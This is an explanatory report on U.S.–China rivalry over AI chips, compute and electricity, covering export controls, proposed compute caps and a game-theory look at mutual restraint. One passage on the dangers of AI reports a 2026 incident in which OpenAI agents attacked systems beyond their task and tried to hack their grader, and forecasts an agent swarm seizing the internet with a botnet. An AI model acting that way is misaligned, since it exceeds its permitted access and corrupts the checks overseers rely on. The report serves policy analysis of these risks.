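# U.S.–China competition and binding limits on AI computing power, chip exports and electricity

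## How do chips and electricity set the pace of AI development?

Advanced AI models run on specialised chips, often hundreds of thousands of them at one site, in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. American companies build most of the leading models and design most of the chips, and Chinese companies are their nearest rivals. Both governments treat the hardware as a matter of national security. Since 2022 the United States has restricted the advanced chips and chipmaking machines that China may buy, while China has pushed its own industry to replace them. People also disagree about whether governments should cap the computing power used for AI or set rules for which users get electricity first. Opponents of such rules argue that a country that slows down alone will hand the technology to the other, while supporters argue that two countries racing each other will build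 something neither can control.

### Compute and its uses

"Compute" means the computing power used to train AI models, run them and do research on them. Its basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A chip's speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. Current AI chips do at least twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a speed given without the number format can be badly misleading.

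Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, compares different chips by converting their computing power into H100-equivalents, named after the H100 chip that the American company Nvidia launched in 2022. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one H100-equivalent as 1.979×10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, the H100's theoretical peak. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts (GW) of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

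Developers use this compute to train models, serve them to users (inference) and run research experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which counts training as part of research, estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving and research in 2025. The training run that produces a released model accounts for a small part of research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts it at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending in stock-market filings. Most of the remainder went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

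These are shares of spending. The final run's share of operations is probably somewhat higher, because experiments keep chips less busy than a final run does. But if OpenAI's 2024 proportion still held in 2025, final runs accounted for only about a twentieth of its compute spending, and a limit that counts only those runs would leave most of the company's research unrestricted.

### From the lithography machine to the grid

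An AI chip begins with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands sells. American and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment in a chip factory. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, mostly to designs by American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging plants, also mostly Taiwanese, join the processor and memory, and server makers build the packaged chips into racks.

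China can carry out most of these steps itself, but its capabilities are weaker at the most advanced levels. Its factories have no extreme-ultraviolet machines, and Epoch AI describes Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, as stuck on 5–7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes, behind those that TSMC uses for Nvidia. Memory is the tighter constraint for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable HBM in 2026 will be 73 times Huawei's.

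Nvidia says more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries help produce Vera Rubin, its newest system. It could replace many of those suppliers, though doing so would take time. Neither Nvidia nor anyone else could replace ASML, TSMC or the memory makers for years. This is the main reason a limit on AI hardware is enforceable, since a government that can bind five companies does not have to monitor thousands of buyers. The United States does need the cooperation of the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments, or it must restrict their companies through the American technology they depend on.

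Control gets harder further down the supply chain. Finished chips are small and valuable and can change hands several times, and many firms can build a data centre. A data centre needs a building, cooling, backup generators and a substation connected to the grid, and some sites have their own power plant. Construction is fairly quick. At Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, builders began clearing land in May 2024. The first building was running by September 2025 and the eighth and last by about November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). The site now holds just over a million H100-equivalents. The largest AI site that Epoch AI had observed in August 2024 held 80,000.

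### What a gigawatt buys

The compute that a site can deliver over a month is the product of four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

One gigawatt can power about 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation installed at Abilene, because each chip and its share of the servers and networking use about 2 kilowatts. Each chip can perform about 2.5×10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at peak speed, but real workloads achieve only part of that because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, is 40%, the 500,000 chips perform about 1.3×10²⁷ operations in 30 days.

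This can be checked against the Abilene data center. Epoch AI estimates that its first building has 103 megawatts (MW) of power for about 50,000 chips, or 2.06 kilowatts per chip. For Rubin, the newest generation, Nvidia gives a figure of 40,000 chips per 100 MW, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, but these chips are also far faster.

| | Blackwell, round figures | Abilene, November 2026 | Rubin, Nvidia's design figures |
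|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 GW | 0.824 GW | 1 GW |
| Chips | 500,000 | about 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Peak 8-bit operations per second, whole site | 2.5×10²¹ | 2.02×10²¹ | 7×10²¹ |
| 8-bit operations in 30 days at 40% | 2.6×10²⁷ | 2.1×10²⁷ | 7.3×10²⁷ |
| 16-bit operations in 30 days at 40% | 1.3×10²⁷ | about 1×10²⁷ | 1.7×10²⁷ |

The current estimate is therefore about 7×10²⁷ operations a month in the 8-bit format, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use. The least certain input is utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main phase of training on an Nvidia chip with slower memory and connections than the H100. That range would lower the Rubin figure to between 2.7×10²⁷ and 6.4×10²⁷. The chip count is also Nvidia's own design figure, which an ordinary site may not reach.

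A limit on AI computing power set in megawatts loosens as chips become more efficient. One gigawatt powers nearly three times as much 8-bit computation with Rubin chips as with Blackwell chips. A limit set in operations has to name the number format, because a month of computing at one Rubin site counts as 1.7×10²⁷ operations in one format and 7.3×10²⁷ in another.

The largest data center in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is the one Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware. Microsoft plans to reach 2,263 MW in Wisconsin in 2028. Cooling and other overheads raise such a site's peak demand 20–40% above that of the computing hardware. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware. Servers and networking, including the chips, account for $26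 billion of that, far more than the building and its utility works.

### American chips, Chinese power

The United States has the advantage in chips and China in electricity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, holds that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's AI chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. The scenarios in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* put American compute in 2027 at 7 to 12 times what Chinese firms can get. China generated 10,575 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The U.S. Energy Information Administration (EIA)'s *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) puts American generation at 4,425 TWh in 2025 and forecasts 4,539 TWh for 2026. China's increase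 over 2024, about 480 TWh, would run 55 GW of data centres continuously, while the American increase, 116 TWh, would run 13 GW. China also added some 540 GW of generating capacity in 2025, ten times the 53 GW that EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reports for the United States. China's total capacity reached 4,160 GW by the end of October 2026, according to Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). These capacity figures overstate China's advantage, because nearly half of its capacity is solar and wind, and its average plant ran only 2,406 hours from January to October, 214 fewer than a year earlier. Chinese AI chips also need more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents running on 170 MW, which is about 2.6 times the power per unit of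 compute at Abilene. China's plentiful electricity can make up for this inefficiency, but not for a shortage of chips.

### Where a limit can act

An export control requires a government licence before listed goods, software or services may go to certain countries or users. It applies at the border, early in the supply chain, to lithography machines, memory and finished chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the American controls restrict semiconductors as a means of limiting AI and the compute it needs. Chips that never enter China can therefore matter too, because a Chinese developer may rent them in a data centre in a third country. This practice is called remote access, and Rhodium Group reports that an American rule of November 2026 extended the controls to it. Export controls are law in force, but they limit only what a rival can obtain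 and set no ceiling for the country that issues them.

A compute cap is a binding upper limit on compute. It could apply to a single training run, to a total stock of chips, or to the share of compute that a developer uses to improve its models. It mostly restricts how people use chips that are already in data centres, so whoever enforces it needs to know what those chips are doing. The spending figures from OpenAI and the two Chinese firms show why the form of the cap matters. A per-run cap misses the experiments, while a cap on the improvement share covers them but requires someone to separate research from ordinary service. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlines possible American legislation that would include "speed limits" on AI systems building their own successors. Those limits could be compute caps, but they need not be.

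An energy allocation mandate is a binding rule on which users get electricity or grid connections, in what order and on what terms. Grid operators and regulators can use it to speed up AI development by putting data centres at the front of the queue, or slow it down by putting them at the back. The rule is blunt because a megawatt used to train a new model is indistinguishable at the substation from one used to answer customers' questions. Developers that can generate their own power on site, as with the gas turbines at Abilene, also escape any rule that covers only grid connections.

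### When compute does the research

Until recently, people supplied the labour of AI research and compute was their equipment. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little step-by-step instruction, are changing this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also describes an experiment on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, $18,000 is very little for that much research labour, and a laboratory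 can get more of it by adding chips.

Autonomous AI infrastructure consists of large numbers of agents, operating at the scale of a data centre, that do research, cyber or military work with little human direction. If the agents do AI research, the result is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, but "full" recursive self-improvement, which would need no human work, does not yet exist.

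Both developments raise the strategic value of compute, because a country with more chips can run more agents and experiments, which produce better models that use the same chips more effectively. People disagree about how far this advantage compounds. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls expect full self-improvement soon and see a short period in which an American lead in compute could prove decisive. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, plays self-improvement down as one more step in normal AI development. Each position suits its holder's business, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia would like to sell to them. Anthropic concedes that chip production or grid expansion might turn out to limit progress, though it thinks a stall unlikely. If it is wrong about that, the physical supply chain would already be limiting AI development without any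 legislation.

The case for slowing AI development rests on three dangers. The first is loss of control, where AI systems pursue aims that nobody gave them and their developers cannot reliably stop them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei forecasts that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. The second danger is catastrophic misuse, where people use a capable model to mount a large cyberattack or build a biological weapon. The third is military use, which can be destabilising even when the systems work as their owners intend, if it gives one state reason to fear a disarming first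 strike or leaves commanders too little time to check the systems' recommendations.

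## How can rivalry between two states produce binding limits on AI?

A government that fears losing a race can try to hold back its rival, for example with export controls. It is less obvious why rivalry would lead a government to limit its own developers. Rivalry might produce some kind of binding limit in five ways, which differ a good deal in who is limited and how long the limit is likely to last.

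### Five routes to a limit

The simplest route is for one government to decide that AI will shape military power and forbid companies to supply an input that its rival cannot yet make. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add a chip or a customer to its lists without a new vote in Congress. CSIS describes a paired strategy in which Washington uses the controls to restrict China's compute and uses industrial policy and foreign partnerships to expand America's. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Export controls work best against large purchases. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, in early 2025 that he expected some smuggling and that a Chinese company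 could get tens of thousands of chips despite the controls. A million chips, worth tens of billions of dollars, would be harder to get.

A Chinese advance or a gap in existing controls can trigger a new control. The November 2026 rule on remote access came amid reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia computing power to Chinese customers. BIS issued the rule, but Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it.

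A government could also tighten chip export controls, wait for its rival's progress to slow, and then use part of its larger lead to slow its own developers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could tighten the controls alone, but slowing American developers would need an act of Congress, since no American law now caps compute. The likely trigger is a serious accident at an American laboratory while Washington feels safely ahead. Dario Amodei is the best-known advocate of this combination. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he supports three chip bills (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security) alongside his domestic speed limits.

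Mutual restraint would instead rest on a shared fear that uncontrolled AI would harm both countries, whoever built it. The two presidents would have to negotiate, and each state would then bind its own companies. In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and a cap on private developers would probably need a statute as well. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, and the State Council can regulate companies directly. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the sequence that many safety advocates hope for, in which the danger becomes obvious, the American government "wakes up", and a treaty with China and strict rules at home become politically possible together. In 2025 Amodei thought that only a "truly convincing demonstration" of danger to civilisation could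 move two competing superpowers, and that nobody had one. The OpenAI swarm incident of 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything before it, though it did little damage. Before the two governments met that September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that AI control is short of time rather than chips, energy or capital, and that the governments could help create that time.

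A government can also use a limit as bargaining leverage, which it would rather trade away than keep. The president can already make such trades at a summit or during a trade dispute, because BIS can grant or refuse licences for particular chips, such as Nvidia's H200. In Rhodium's transactional scenario, Trump has Chinese developers get remote access to compute through the big American cloud companies, so that Washington can cut it off. Amodei similarly said in 2025 that a cloud company can withdraw rented chips at once, whereas a developer that owns chips can train one model after another.

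That leverage comes with a smaller compute gap. Rhodium estimates that the gap would fall from 7 to 1 in 2027 to either 5 to 1 or 3 to 1 by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production goes. Under strict enforcement, it would be between 5 to 1 and 17 to 1 in 2030. A government cannot fully pursue both policies, because controls it is willing to trade away do not reliably hold a rival back, and Beijing has good reason to keep building its own chips in the meantime. Rhodium expects a muddled policy between the two.

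Wartime rationing is the most speculative of the five. A blockade of Taiwan would cut off most of the world's supply of leading AI chips, and each government would have to ration the rest. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets the American president put government orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary direct electricity generation and connections in a war or emergency. China could use its National Defence Mobilisation Law and its state-owned grid companies. As a precedent, the American War Production Board divided steel, copper and aluminium among the agencies that needed them during the Second World War. Such rationing would tightly restrict commercial developers while sending chips and power to military AI, so it could limit total compute without slowing the most dangerous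 uses.

### Fear of losing

Fear of a rival makes export controls popular and domestic limits very hard to pass. Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had warned a month earlier that a policy delaying American models "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), a conservative commentary, quotes both men against Amodei's plan. Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on the same grounds. The Megaspeed affair prompted both responses. The administration tightened controls on China, while Croucher (2026) concluded in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* that America should accelerate.

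Some of this fear is useful to the people who spread it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the race with China to argue for military partnerships and lighter regulation. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety rules. Their interest is a reason to check the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Amodei, who wants regulation, told ChinaTalk that this warning was "absolutely correct".

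The weight of this warning depends on how much a limit would hold back American developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety laws under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of a training run. With a tenfold advantage in compute, an American developer could then train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times. Competition with China is therefore a poor argument against testing and reporting rules, but a much better one against pacing, which is meant to delay development by months.

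### A game of restraint

A simple game shows why two governments might both race even though both would prefer not to. Each chooses either to restrain its AI development or to race. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the U.S. payoff listed first.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Washington expects China to hold back, racing gives it 4 instead of 3. If it expects China to race, racing gives it 1 instead of 0. Racing is better in both cases, and Beijing faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Qi quotes, thinks American companies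 are in this position: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

Now suppose both governments come to believe that whoever races alone may lose control of what it builds, and that this lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2. A government that expects restraint now does better to restrain as well, since 3 beats 2, and mutual restraint becomes stable. But mutual racing is stable too, because restraining alone still gives 0 against 1. The outcome depends on trust. If *p* is the probability that the other side restrains, then

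payoff from restraining = 3*p*

payoff from racing = 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

and restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. In the original game no amount of trust was enough. Both governments also have to see the danger. If Beijing still values racing alone at 4, it will race, and Washington will do the same.

The threshold rises as the consequences of being left behind get worse. Writers in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that the race is misguided, but they also say that winning might bring unassailable military dominance and that coming second might mean annihilation if war broke out. If the payoff from restraining alone is −9 instead of 0, *p* has to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. Very few governments have ever trusted a rival that much. A lead lowers the threshold for the country that holds it. If America's stock of chips raised its own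 payoff from restraining alone to 0.5, *p* would have to exceed only one third.

Amodei's conditions for an agreement make sense in these terms. He wants it to be highly verifiable, which raises *p*, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, which reduces the harm to a country that restrains itself alone. The Patriot Post objects that his plan requires America to hold back before it can know that China will follow. The American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) likewise makes reciprocal Chinese restraint a requirement of any pause or pacing.

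Chip export controls that reduce how much the United States needs to trust China also make China trust the United States less. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described Amodei's September essay as proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained, accurately, that Amodei accepts the need for Chinese cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Amodei argues that the lead strengthens Washington's negotiating position. That may be true, but his plan asks Beijing to accept restraint from the country that is restricting its access to chips.

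### How a lead could pay for caution

In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei said that two evenly matched countries would have no room for caution. Each would have to worry that the other's AI was unsafe and that the other would use it to dominate. A country two years ahead could spend six months of that lead on safety and still be ahead. It could stay ahead by accelerating, but that would use up the time it needed for caution. He argued that export controls widen the gap without using up that time.

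By September 2026 he was arguing that democracies could slow down by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, but no further, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). Rhodium argues more strictly that if full recursive self-improvement is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can pace itself only if China is slowed in parallel. Controls gave America extra room for caution in the 2025 version of the argument, but Rhodium makes them a precondition for it and therefore calls this a case for maximal controls.

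The arithmetic is short:

affordable slowdown = (lead − margin to keep) ÷ rival's speed

Suppose the United States leads its rival by 9 months of progress, measured at the rival's present speed, and wants to keep a 3-month margin. It could then stop for 6 months or run at half speed for a year. If controls halve the rival's speed, the rival needs 12 months to make the same 6 months of progress, so the United States could stop for 12 months. The slower rival would then need another 6 months to cover the remaining margin. The United States could also run at half speed indefinitely without losing ground.

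This assumes someone can measure the lead. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models "several months or more" behind, which could mean almost no budget or a comfortable one. The 2026 Stanford AI Index, which Qi cites, found a performance gap of just 2.7% between the two countries' top models. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) points out that a lead can also vanish overnight if China steals a model's weights or distils the model.

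The controls also have to slow China's progress. Strict enforcement in Rhodium's scenario doubles the compute gap in 2027, from 6 to 12, but that would probably not halve China's pace. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes a laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast, close to the square root of the increase, because research does not divide neatly among more machines. If the same relation held for China, halving its compute would leave it with about 70% of its speed, and the acceptable slowdown would rise from 6 months to about 8½. Reaching 12 months would require taking away roughly three-quarters of its compute. The 12-month case therefore seems optimistic, although these figures extend one rough estimate well beyond its original purpose.

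The formula assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader's, which may cause an error in the opposite direction. *America First*, a newsletter essay, suggests that if Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distilling American models, slower American releases would slow them too, and the United States might be able to control the pace of frontier AI development alone. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation. Nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's capability comes from American models, and Chinese teams have invented methods that American laboratories now use.

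Finally, developers have to use the time well. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thinks researchers can learn more from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. But even the favourable case above gives developers only one year. If he is right about how much time the work needs, a nine-month lead would probably not be enough, and the United States would need a much larger lead or an agreement with China.

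### What does it mean to lead?

This argument assumes that being ahead in AI is worth a great deal. The strongest objection comes from Bauschard, who writes about AI and education and finds that claim "more asserted than demonstrated". Different countries may lead in benchmark scores, cyber defence, robotics, factory automation and number of users. He asks how large an advantage would have to be, how long it would last, and how a better model would lead to military domination. Even with a better model, drones still need minerals, factories, trained engineers and people to move them to the battlefield.

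The two governments seem to be competing for partly different things. Brookings describes Chinese programmes that aim to integrate AI into manufacturing, health care and public services, while American companies keep a clear lead in overall model performance. A year's delay at the frontier might set America back a lot in the contest over model performance but only a little in the contest to integrate AI into the economy and public services.

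In defence of the lead, Anthropic argues that the countries in front can shape the rules and norms for AI. Amodei, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, fears that Chinese projects would either lose control of their systems or use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Neither argument addresses how many months of lead matter. Parrack makes a better case by measuring the lead in compute instead of months. He argues that America's roughly ninefold advantage in compute matters more than its few months' lead in research. Counting China's compute as one unit, if China put half of it into research and America matched that amount, America would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much for running AI in the economy and in defence. On this view, America could cap research compute and still field several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

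Parrack answers the question "lead in what?" fairly well, although the answer depends on the chips staying out of Chinese hands and on being able to turn compute into useful work. It doesn't establish how much of a lead is enough. Bauschard accepts that a specific gap could be dangerous, such as a Chinese ability to do damage to American infrastructure that American systems could not detect or repair. His objection therefore applies mostly to the 3-month margin in the arithmetic, which is an assumption, and nobody has derived a better figure. If a few months' difference between models changes little, the margin could be zero and America could use all 9 months of its lead. If full recursive self-improvement gives the first country to reach it a decisive advantage, even a 9-month lead may be too short to give up any of it. Rhodium calls this the fundamental question, and it is still open.

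## What do U.S. export controls on AI chips restrict?

A strategy of using an American lead in AI to make time for safety work needs export controls that hold China back. The current controls determine which chips need a licence, which countries and customers the requirement covers, and how officials decide on applications, but they do not ban sales to China outright. The U.S. government has changed all of these rules since 2022, sometimes loosening one while tightening another.

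### How a control works

A control on AI chips starts from a score. BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100's TPP in the 8-bit format is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The 16-bit format gives the same score, because the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long. If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest one counts. Exporting a data-centre chip to China requires a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is above 1,600 and it has enough performance per square millimetre of silicon.

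The licence requirement also depends on the destination. BIS applies its strictest chip rules to Macau and to Country Group D:5, the countries under a U.S. arms embargo. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, lists 22 countries in the group as of January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Exporters can still sell where a licence is required if officials approve the application. Officials can review applications with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, so a change in review policy can open or close a market even if the list of controlled chips stays the same.

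Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement has covered any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the buyer operates. Otherwise, a Chinese company could easily avoid the requirement by setting up a subsidiary in Malaysia.

The controls also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law applies to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or machinery. TSMC's factories depend on American equipment, so an Nvidia chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a Chinese buyer needs an American licence. In December 2024, BIS extended the rule to more foreign-made goods and tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*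 (2024).

BIS can also restrict a specific company by putting it on the Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to sell it goods under American jurisdiction, often including goods far below any TPP threshold. A listed company can get around this by buying through an unlisted affiliate. In September 2025 BIS made the licence requirement apply automatically to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. BIS then suspended this change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of a trade deal with China (International Trade Insights, 2025).

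### The first controls and the reasons for them

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of both advanced chips and the machines for making them. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says officials did this because they expected foreign armies and intelligence services to use AI for faster military decisions, autonomous weapons systems, electronic warfare and the mass surveillance of citizens. The controls nevertheless covered every buyer in China, civilian or military. A chip sold to a shopping site can later be used for military work, and the exporter has little means of knowing.

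The 2022 rule covered only chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold Chinese customers versions with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, added the measure of performance per square millimetre, and extended the rules to more countries. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the stated aim was to close loopholes and restrict Beijing's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

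Officials feared what a hostile state would do with AI that worked as intended, and these reasons had little to do with AI systems escaping human control. The 2025 framework was still mainly a rule about who should have the chips, but it came a little closer to the concern about control. It quoted a memorandum by President Biden that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked sufficient protections.

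### The Diffusion rule: quotas for most of the world

The AI Diffusion rule is the closest any government has come to an international compute cap. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with stricter or looser terms for each of three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 close allies faced almost no limit. Macau and the D:5 countries faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, including India, Poland and Switzerland, got a quota.

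Officials argued that exporting advanced models or the chips to train them raises the risk of theft or diversion, even when the destination is an ally. They also argued that foreign companies need many chips if the world is to benefit from AI, and that American developers need to keep their lead, which may require building abroad. The quotas were meant to reconcile these aims by leaving room for ordinary use, while the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised to keep "frontier training at home".

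BIS set the quotas in TPP. Perkins Coie gives the basic national quota as 790 million TPP. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed gives the allowances for smaller orders and for "national verified end users", companies that met American security requirements. Dividing these figures by the H100's TPP score gives the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| Limit for a middle-tier country | TPP | H100 chips |
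|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National quota | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National quota after an agreement with Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One national verified user, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| One national verified user, after two years | about 5.1 billion | 320,000 |

The national quota was small by 2026 standards. Abilene alone now has about twenty times as much compute. Because BIS set the quota in TPP, better chips would not have allowed a country more compute, as they do under a limit set in megawatts. A country could have filled its quota of 790 million TPP with 50,000 H100s or about 5,600 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which need only about 14 MW.

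By design, a country could exceed its national quota, because verified companies had separate allowances. Two national verified users at their full allowance would have held 640,000 H100s, almost 13 times the country's basic quota. The largest American cloud companies could apply for a "universal" status with limits set as shares. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, such a company could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied countries, and less than 7% in any one of those countries outside the group. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have put just under 70,000 in Malaysia. The national quotas limited buyers whom Washington had not vetted, while vetted companies faced limits on where they built but no ceiling on how much they built in total.

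The rule also set no limit on computing power in the United States, and no other government had agreed to it. The U.S. government used its control over the supply chain to assign quotas to most of the world.

The quotas never took effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department's reasons were that the rule stifled American innovation, burdened companies with regulation and damaged relations with friendly countries, according to TBPN Digest's *US scraps AI diffusion rule opening chip sales to allies* (2025). Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all publicly opposed it. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the quotas "poorly calibrated" in *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) and objected that they applied to mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them or how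 few they bought.

The industry stood to lose sales, but the diplomatic objection was separate. Governments in the middle tier, including several U.S. treaty allies, had not been consulted as partners in a limit. Nobody enforced the rule, so TBPN Digest goes too far when it also concludes that the rule's reasoning failed in practice because countries without Nvidia chips turned to Chinese ones. The episode does show that BIS could write a compute quota for most of the world in a common unit under existing law, but the quota failed politically before anyone learned whether it would work.

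The way the administration dropped the Diffusion rule also created legal uncertainty. BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months. Because the rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, exporters could wonder whether that requirement had lapsed as well. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the question was whether Chinese AI companies in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries without the required licences. BIS did not answer the legal question until 31 May 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that such sales had needed a licence all along. The guidance added that genuine data-centre operators did not have to switch off the chips they already had.

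### The H20 and H200 reversals

While the rules for third countries were unsettled, policy on direct sales to China changed direction twice. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is about 2,370, half the main threshold, but its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good at running models. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it said it would grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that selling China a lesser chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales.

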